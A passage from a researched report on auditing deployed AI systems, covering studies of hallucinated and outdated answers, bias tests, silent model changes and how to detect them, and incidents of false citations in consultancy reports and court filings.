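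Products made for researchers did no better. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers, while three tools sold for scientific work did so for none. Depending on the tool, topic overviews included between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning. The ranking is uncertain with so few papers, but no tool was close to reliable.

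If a deployment cites research, the organisation should check every reference against a retraction database instead of asking a model whether the paper has been retracted. The auditor can test that control by planting a few retracted papers among the documents and counting the warnings.

### Answer keys that go out of date

Propel's sample question on the maximum SNAP benefit had an outdated answer, and so do many questions in published benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular factual benchmarks, the oldest from 2017. They searched the web for current answers to the questions whose answers can change, then compared them with the answer keys. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were out of date. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

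They then ran eight models on the same questions. The models gave current answers that were scored as wrong under the old answer key on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Both ranges exclude questions whose answers don't change, so the effect on a benchmark's overall score is smaller.

The current answers contain errors too. People checked a sample and found that about 90% matched the search evidence, so in the worst case roughly ten percentage points of each outdated share could be errors in the new key. The highest model result also looks suspicious. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that was wrong under the original key on 24.06% of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions. Only 24.19% of those items were outdated, so it must have given the current answer to almost every one. But Jiang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini to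 extract the current answers from the search results, so some of the agreement may come from using the same model for both.

An auditor's answer key will also go out of date. Each answer should have a source, the date from which it applies and, where possible, a date for rechecking it. The auditor should keep old answers to help recognise outdated outputs.

### One bias audit, repeated a year later

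Facchini tested whether a bias audit still describes a model after a year. Each model acted as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names covered two genders and six origins. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

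The first round, on 14 September 2025, tested four models on a pitch for a language-learning tool. The second, exactly a year later, used byte-identical prompt files. By then only one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its 2025 name through the same route. The second round added five newer models. A third round, in October 2026, tested six models on the original pitch and five other pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls over 13 months.

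GPT-4.1's results for some of the nine differences Facchini measured appear below. Each figure is the gap between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Difference in GPT-4.1's investments | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 | p for the one-year change, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite minus other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.585 |
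| French minus White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.131 |
| Chinese minus American universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.312 |
| Female minus male names | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.000 |

A joint test of all nine differences gave p = 0.005, so a change this large in the overall pattern would rarely arise by chance. The premium for an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966.

The p-values in the last column, adjusted for the nine tests, are all far from significant. They are calculated by treating the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as independent evidence. This is right for gender and origin, because if a model happens to favour one French name, the 150 calls with that name repeat the same preference and provide little evidence about French founders in general. Treating the calls as independent instead makes the changes for elite universities, French names and both foreign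 university locations significant. An auditor could therefore report that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias had changed, but not that its preference for French founders had disappeared.

The joint result is stronger evidence if an unchanged model varies little between runs. GPT-4.1's September and October 2026 runs did not differ detectably, which suggests that the change over the year was real. But Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, although its reported version stayed the same, and the change remained detectable in a name-level analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so it is unclear how much of this is normal variation.

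The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model produced them. The attribution to GPT-4.1 relies on the code that made the calls, because OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Facchini therefore claims only that the responses under the name GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed the software and hardware that run it. The study has other limits too: it covers a single task, nobody checked how people or models perceive the names it uses, and Facchini developed its theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds.

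The premium for elite universities itself persisted. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across models from five developers. In October, it was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, all except GPT-5.6 Sol on a climate technology pitch. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, because education is not a protected trait and investors might have economic reasons to value it. The tests also compared only three elite universities with three others.

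A bias can persist in a new model version but appear in a different output. When DeepSeek-V3.1 invested, it offered elite founders 30,435 euros more on average. In its successor, that gap fell to 9,403 euros, but the gap in how often the model invested at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Elite founders' overall advantage more than doubled, yet an auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported less bias.

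### Retirements and unannounced changes

Facchini also read the providers' public documentation and contracts, and compared the notice they promise before retiring a model with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider | Minimum notice in its documentation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411, retired on 31 May 2026 |
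| Google | None for stable versions | Gave about 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash, shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew the model from the service used in the study on 14 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remains available, with retirement no earlier than September 2027 |

None of these notice periods is as long as the year between two annual audits, and OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, though large customers may negotiate better terms.

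The same model name can also lead to a different model later. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. Even a fixed version may not behave the same over time. Anthropic's promise to keep fixed versions stable does not cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, and OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect outputs.

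Some changes go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

An organisation can watch for such changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Because these probabilities vary between requests, they used a statistical test to compare the averages before and after a given time. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 services at ten providers for more than four months. At six of those providers, they found 36 likely changes, or a little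 over one per service per year.

Only about a quarter of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the output text. An auditor finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, then repeats those prompts at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for most of the 131 services they tried. The method won't suit models that don't accept a temperature setting, such as Claude Fable 5.1 in Facchini's study.

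Both methods can detect changes that no user would notice. The 2025 method can detect a single step of extra training. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the audit's tests, not a finding about bias or accuracy.

### What to record and when to test again

For every response, the auditor should save the model name requested, the version the provider reports, the date, the settings, the exact prompt and the scoring rules, so that someone can repeat the test. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt only because the 2025 files had survived. The reported version is necessary but not sufficient, as the change in Claude Fable 5.1 shows.

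A knowledge cutoff measured on general news may not hold for benefits rules, so the auditor should write dated questions from the deployment's own field. At a benefits office, these could ask for the income limits, deductions and maximum benefits for each of the past five fiscal years, with retrieval switched off. If the latest limits the model gets right are for 2024, every later figure has to come from the document store. The federal limits change only once a year, so questions about rules that changed in other months help narrow down the cutoff. The auditor can then ask the same questions without the year and with retrieval switched on to see how often applicants would get an old figure.

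The main tests, including the paired tests for bias, should be repeated after a new model version, a retirement notice, a redirect, a monitoring alarm, or a change to the organisation's own instructions or documents. A successor model should be tested on the full set of outputs.

The most predictable failure at a benefits office comes when new income limits take effect each 1 October. Tests repeated only when the model changes would miss it, so the office needs a test on that date every year. It also needs a smaller test every month or so, in case the provider has changed something without notice.

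The first audit should include at least two complete runs in different weeks, to measure the normal variation that Facchini could not. Suppose an assistant gives an outdated limit in 15 of 500 answers in one run and 25 of 500 in another, with no known change between them. If a later run has 28 outdated answers, the auditor has no good evidence that the assistant has become worse. If it has 60, something has probably changed, and the auditor can start looking for the cause in the saved versions, prompts and documents.

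## Tests of products in public use

Some researchers test a finished product, such as a legal research tool or a city's chatbot, by questioning it as a user would. The product's own search, instructions and filters affect the answers, and people who know the subject judge them. Such a test is closer to an audit of a deployment than a benchmark is, since a benchmark measures a model under conditions that its testers set.

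Testing products in public use is slow because experts have to read every answer, so a study may use 30 or 200 questions where a benchmark uses thousands. Testers usually have little more than black-box access, so they can show that an answer is wrong but often have to guess why.

### Invented law and overruled law

In early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal databases, were selling AI tools that search those databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the tools on 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them by how badly the tools did. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

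People with legal training first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. If an answer was correct, they then checked whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
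|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column is a further calculation. Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, but only because most of its answers were incomplete. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to documents.

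A fourth reviewer, who had not seen the first scores, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 41. That is good agreement for legal work, but the disagreements mean that a gap of a few points between two tools could come from the grading.

Scoring whole answers also penalises long ones. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If errors were spread evenly over the words, a tool as error-prone as Lexis+ AI would hallucinate on about 26% of questions at Westlaw's length, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, avoided this problem by also counting individual claims. They tested eight research systems, not commercial products, on 317 legal questions. One system built on GPT-5 had at least one hallucinated claim in 36% of its answers about European data protection law, but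 only 5.6% of its claims were hallucinated. (They also give a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems it is higher than the rate for all hallucinated claims, which is impossible if both use the same evidence.)

Magesh and colleagues describe both invented and outdated law in the tools' answers. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, and Lexis+ AI presented an old California rule on searching cars as current law, citing the decision that had overturned it. The study doesn't count the two kinds of error separately. The closest category to outdated law, "inapplicable authority", contributed to 38% of Lexis's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's, but it includes sources from the wrong state, court or statute as well as overruled ones. The study also doesn't measure bias, because its questions didn't vary the person asking.

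Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations in a second step and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If they are right, a control against outdated law was removing the citation that would let a lawyer spot the overruled case.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and say their rate is not an estimate for lawyers' queries in general. An auditor would need the company's questions and scoring rule to compare the two figures.

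LexisNexis says in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. That promise covers very little, because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but those are easy to check by looking them up, whereas someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the claim.

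The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers were using results from Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides, to challenge a company executive's claim about the main tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the main tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

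Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the companies' current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the test doesn't cover the newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel, both released in 2025. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same fault in both companies' AI tools, saying they "often" cited real cases that didn't support the point. This is one lawyer's experience, so it doesn't show how frequently the fault occurs overall.

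Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) comes closest to a follow-up. It put 200 research questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. This human baseline shows what an organisation would get without the product. But vendors had to opt in and could withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The results therefore cover only vendors willing to have their scores published, and can't show whether the tools tested in 2024 have improved.

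### Old facts and invented quotes in one score

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test of news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and were chosen without regard to difficulty. In total, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages, without knowing which assistant had produced them.

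The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding opinions that the source didn't contain). On each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant the errors could materially mislead a reader.

Of the answers tested, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. All four assistants had accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers. The 45% and 76% figures cover every type of significant issue, so they are much higher than the rate of false answers.

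Even the 20% figure combines two of the three risks. The EBU's press release describes it as including "hallucinated details and outdated information" (EBU, 2025). Some errors were plainly outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors were inventions, such as two quotations about a strike in Birmingham that Perplexity attributed to named organisations and that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

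The journalists scored quotations separately, which makes it possible to divide the errors roughly by type. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% (about 126) had significant problems with it. About 542 answers had a significant accuracy problem of any kind, so roughly three quarters of those had no serious fault in a quotation and must contain other factual errors. Outdated information was one of the most common, according to the report, but no count is given. Asking the journalists one more question, whether the statement had once been true, would have provided it.

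The study didn't test for bias, but it found that assistants linked to sources more consistently in English than in other languages. This could leave people using other languages less able to check an answer. However, different journalists judged each language, so a difference in ratings may come from the judges.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That fall is too large to be chance, but the second test had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. It also used the free versions of three assistants that the first had tested in paid versions. Significant accuracy problems alone fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

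The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act on it.

OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT before the results were published, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026.

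Newer tests use different questions, so they can't update that number. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which an accuracy score alone would not detect.

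### Lawful elsewhere, illegal in New York

New York City launched a chatbot for small businesses in autumn 2023, built on Microsoft's technology and meant to draw on the city's own websites. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup, publishing with the local newsroom THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The reporters asked it questions a business owner might ask and checked the answers against the city's rules. The chatbot made errors about housing policy, labour law and consumer rights, according to THE CITY (2024).

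This was journalism rather than a sampled test, so it produced examples but no error rate. A few examples can show that a public service gives unlawful advice, but they cannot show whether a later version gives less of it.

A New York business chatbot said that landlords needn't accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz points out that, according to the city's website, such refusals have been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* reports that the chatbot also said shops could refuse cash, a practice the city banned in 2020.

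Both answers were once true in New York, so they count as outdated. But the chatbot could also have learned them from text about places where such refusals are still legal. Feng's study of Medicaid limits had the same difficulty. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could ask about a local rule that differs from rules elsewhere but has never changed. If the chatbot gets that wrong too, the cause is probably confusion between places.

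The rental-assistance answer would mainly harm poorer tenants. The chatbot might give every landlord the same answer, so this harm doesn't show bias in the sense of different outputs for different users. An auditor who looks only for such differences would miss harm to people who never use the product.

New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that then-mayor Eric Adams promised fixes, and that the site began warning visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The warning didn't correct any answers, and it excluded one of the main uses people were likely to have for the chatbot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and said ending it would help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI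 chatbot* (2026).

### Voting advice that led to two parties

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters to parties. According to Particle News' *Dutch Regulator Warns Voters Off AI Chatbots*, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the authority used simulated voters whose views matched particular parties' positions. It scored the chatbots' advice by which party came first.

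*AP warns* (2025), an announcement by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first for simulated voters in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. Some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, hardly ever came first, even for simulated voters who matched them.

The 56% means little without knowing how often correct advice would have put those two parties first. If there were ten simulated voters for each of 12 parties, correct advice would do so in 20 of 120 cases, or 17%, and 56% would be far too high. If the mix of voters instead matched the opinion polls, which the PVV was leading, the correct share would be much higher. The CDA result is better evidence of bias because each simulated voter had a known best match. Before citing the 56%, an auditor should check the authority's full report for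 the mix of voters and the number of runs.

This is the only one of the four tests that measures bias directly, in this case between voters with different views, but it can't show the cause. A chatbot might misstate a party's position (a hallucination), rely on an old manifesto (outdated data), or give the positions correctly and still favour the parties that appear most in its training data. The recommended party could be the same in all three cases. The authority said that the chatbots were not deliberately biased and that the faults followed from how they work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. To identify the fault, a tester would have to ask each chatbot for the parties' positions separately and check them against current manifestos.

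### When a hallucination is also a bias

An error in speech transcription can involve both hallucination and bias. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech-to-text model, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. The collection contains recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

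About 1% of the transcriptions contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). For 13,000 clips, that is about 130 inventions, some 50 of them harmful. The harmful ones described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

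Whisper tends to insert text where a recording is silent, so its hallucinations can be biased against people who pause more often, such as some speakers with aphasia. If it inserted a false sentence in one of every 500 long pauses, regardless of who was speaking, someone who made two long pauses per recording would get a false sentence in about 0.4% of recordings. A speaker with aphasia who made ten would get one in about 2%, or about five times as often.

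An overall rate would hide this. If one recording in ten came from a speaker with aphasia, the average would be 0.56%, which looks low. A paired test that changed the speaker's name would also miss it. An auditor could instead lengthen the pauses in a set of recordings without changing the words, and compare the transcripts. The auditor could then compare real speakers with and without aphasia, because pauses may not be the only difference that matters.

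Developers have since worked on the fault, mostly using recordings that contain no speech, so any text Whisper produces is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for the same version on other clips, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal values. The rate clearly depends heavily on the choice of clips, and none of these figures applies to recordings of people talking.

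*CrisperWhisper* (2024) has the more relevant test for speakers with aphasia. It ran a modified Whisper on the audio files Koenecke and colleagues had used. The modified model produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text a model invents while someone is speaking. That seems likely for nonsense, but a reviewer who reads the transcript without listening to the recording may miss a plausible sentence about violence.

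### What an auditor can copy

Each design has a feature that costs little to reuse.

| Design feature | Taken from | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions and scoring rule before testing | Magesh and colleagues | Nobody can drop inconvenient results |
| Score truth and support from the source separately | Magesh and colleagues | Finds real citations that don't support the claim |
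| Hide the product's name, and judge answers by the facts on the day they were given | BBC/EBU | Keeps graders' opinions of a company, and later events, out of the scores |
| Have people do the same task without AI | Vals AI | Shows what the organisation would get without the product |
| Use invented users with a known right answer | The Dutch authority | Shows who gets worse advice |

The BBC and EBU have also published a toolkit with a detailed list of error types, including an over-confident tone and false claims about which sources are available. An auditor who uses this list should add two fields for each wrong answer, one for the last date it was true, if any, and one for the group of the person asking. Separate fields work better than a single error category because one answer can be outdated, badly sourced and more common for one group.

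Outsiders have to choose their test questions, and hard ones can inflate the error rate. An internal auditor can avoid this by drawing a random sample from the deployment's logs. Products also change, and Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers shifting even during their study. This is another reason to record the product version with each answer and repeat the tests.

None of the four product tests shows how many people were misled, and surveys give only hints. A third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Exposure also varies by age. In a survey reported in *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34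 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

Auditors can make a better estimate from logs. Suppose a benefits office receives 400 questions a month about income limits, and the assistant answers 5 of a random sample of 100 wrongly. The best estimate is 20 wrong answers a month, but the sample is so small that anything from about 9 to 45 is plausible. To learn how many people acted on the wrong answers, the auditor has to contact some of those who received them. Application records aren't enough, because people who were wrongly told they earned too much may never have applied.

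## Incident reports, court records and surveys

Incident reports and court records describe errors that somebody noticed after they had reached a client, a judge or the public. An auditor can use them to learn the possible consequences of a mistake and which check was missing, but not to estimate how often deployments go wrong, because nobody counts the correct outputs or the errors that go unnoticed.

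### Three cases of false references

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which people on welfare can lose payments. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney about conditions on welfare payments, and cited it to support a point about software design.

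These details come from emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law. Newsday (2025) reports that the text also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the problems.

Deloitte said it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte's staff had described the errors as poor transcription and never mentioned AI.

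Searching a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books in a minute or two, but catching the misuse of Carney's article required opening it. An auditor could also have compared a list of every task that used AI with what the client had approved. That list should include formatting citations, even though it sounds harmless, because a model completing a citation may fill in missing details even when it lacks the correct information.

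The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 fee that Newsday reports. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since the review also examined the system's code, but Deloitte gave no evidence for it in its letter to the department. An auditor would check what now supports each recommendation that had relied on a false citation. The letter's list of changes to the report includes a note on the approved use of AI for the code, but the letter doesn't mention disclosing the use of AI for the citations.

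KPMG's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, described how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report were accurate. Another 28 altered the title, author or date of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero sells software that detects false citations, so it has an interest in finding many. It acknowledges that its tool raises false alarms more often than it misses real faults, because the tool flags anything it can't verify online. But GPTZero published its verdict on every citation, usually with the likely source, so anyone can check its work. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and four organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service,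 disputed the KPMG report's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report, according to *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*.

The number of hallucinated citations among the 45 depends on the definition. GPTZero labeled 16 as hallucinated and was unsure about 12 more, but it considered 40 of the titles fake. It also judged whether each traceable source supported the claim it was cited for. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this result.

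| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Untraceable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only whether the citations were accurate would have passed five, of which one fully supported its claim, and rejected eleven whose sources did support their claims. Reading the sources would have worked better. KPMG's report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. The "agents" in another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, were people.

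GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that an AI research tool produced the citations. This is likely, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The OECD incident monitor's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) states as fact that AI generated the citations, but its summary is labelled "AI generated", so an auditor should cite the investigation instead.

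The report was withdrawn about eight months after publication. By then trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. The false claims remain in any copy an organisation has in its document store.

In the 2026 government case, from Britain, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI answer produced during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, an inventory of approved AI tools might not have prevented the error, because search engines now show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them. Somebody therefore has to look up every case cited in the finished document before it goes to court. The known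 consequence is a public rebuke, in a dispute where the court needed to rely on the prosecutor.

### Counting court decisions

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 17 May 2026, the database listed 1,455. The total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill, and had reached 2,334 when Robert interviewed Charlotin in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

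A case enters the database when a court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that somebody relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. (Charlotin has also built a reference checker based on the database, and so has an interest in the subject, but told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem.)

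Other lists define cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so adding its total to Charlotin's would mix two definitions and probably count many cases twice.

Part of the database's early growth came from adding older decisions, but the dates of the decisions still point to a real increase. Among American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 decisions from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

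The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts for the latest quarters are incomplete. The database grew by about 150 cases between 10 October and late November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 30 or so of the additions were probably older decisions. Late additions could close some of the 86-case gap between the first and third quarters.

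Fewer cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to see. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that had been set aside. Those decisions are real, so a judge who looks one up will find it.

The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases known at the time as a tiny share of American litigation, but adds that courts may have missed others. The entries are also skewed toward the United States, which accounted for about 68% of them in October. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the country is particularly strong because its court records are more accessible.

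An auditor also cannot use the database to rank products. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT was the most commonly named tool, but that could reflect how many people use it. Between 30 and 40 entries named products sold to lawyers, so citations from specialist tools also need checking.

The database is more useful for studying consequences. About a fifth of those 587 entries record a professional sanction. Where there was a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been candid once the error came to light. An auditor should therefore look for a written procedure that specifies who tells affected people about an error and how soon.

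### A chatbot's promise and a screening tool's rejections

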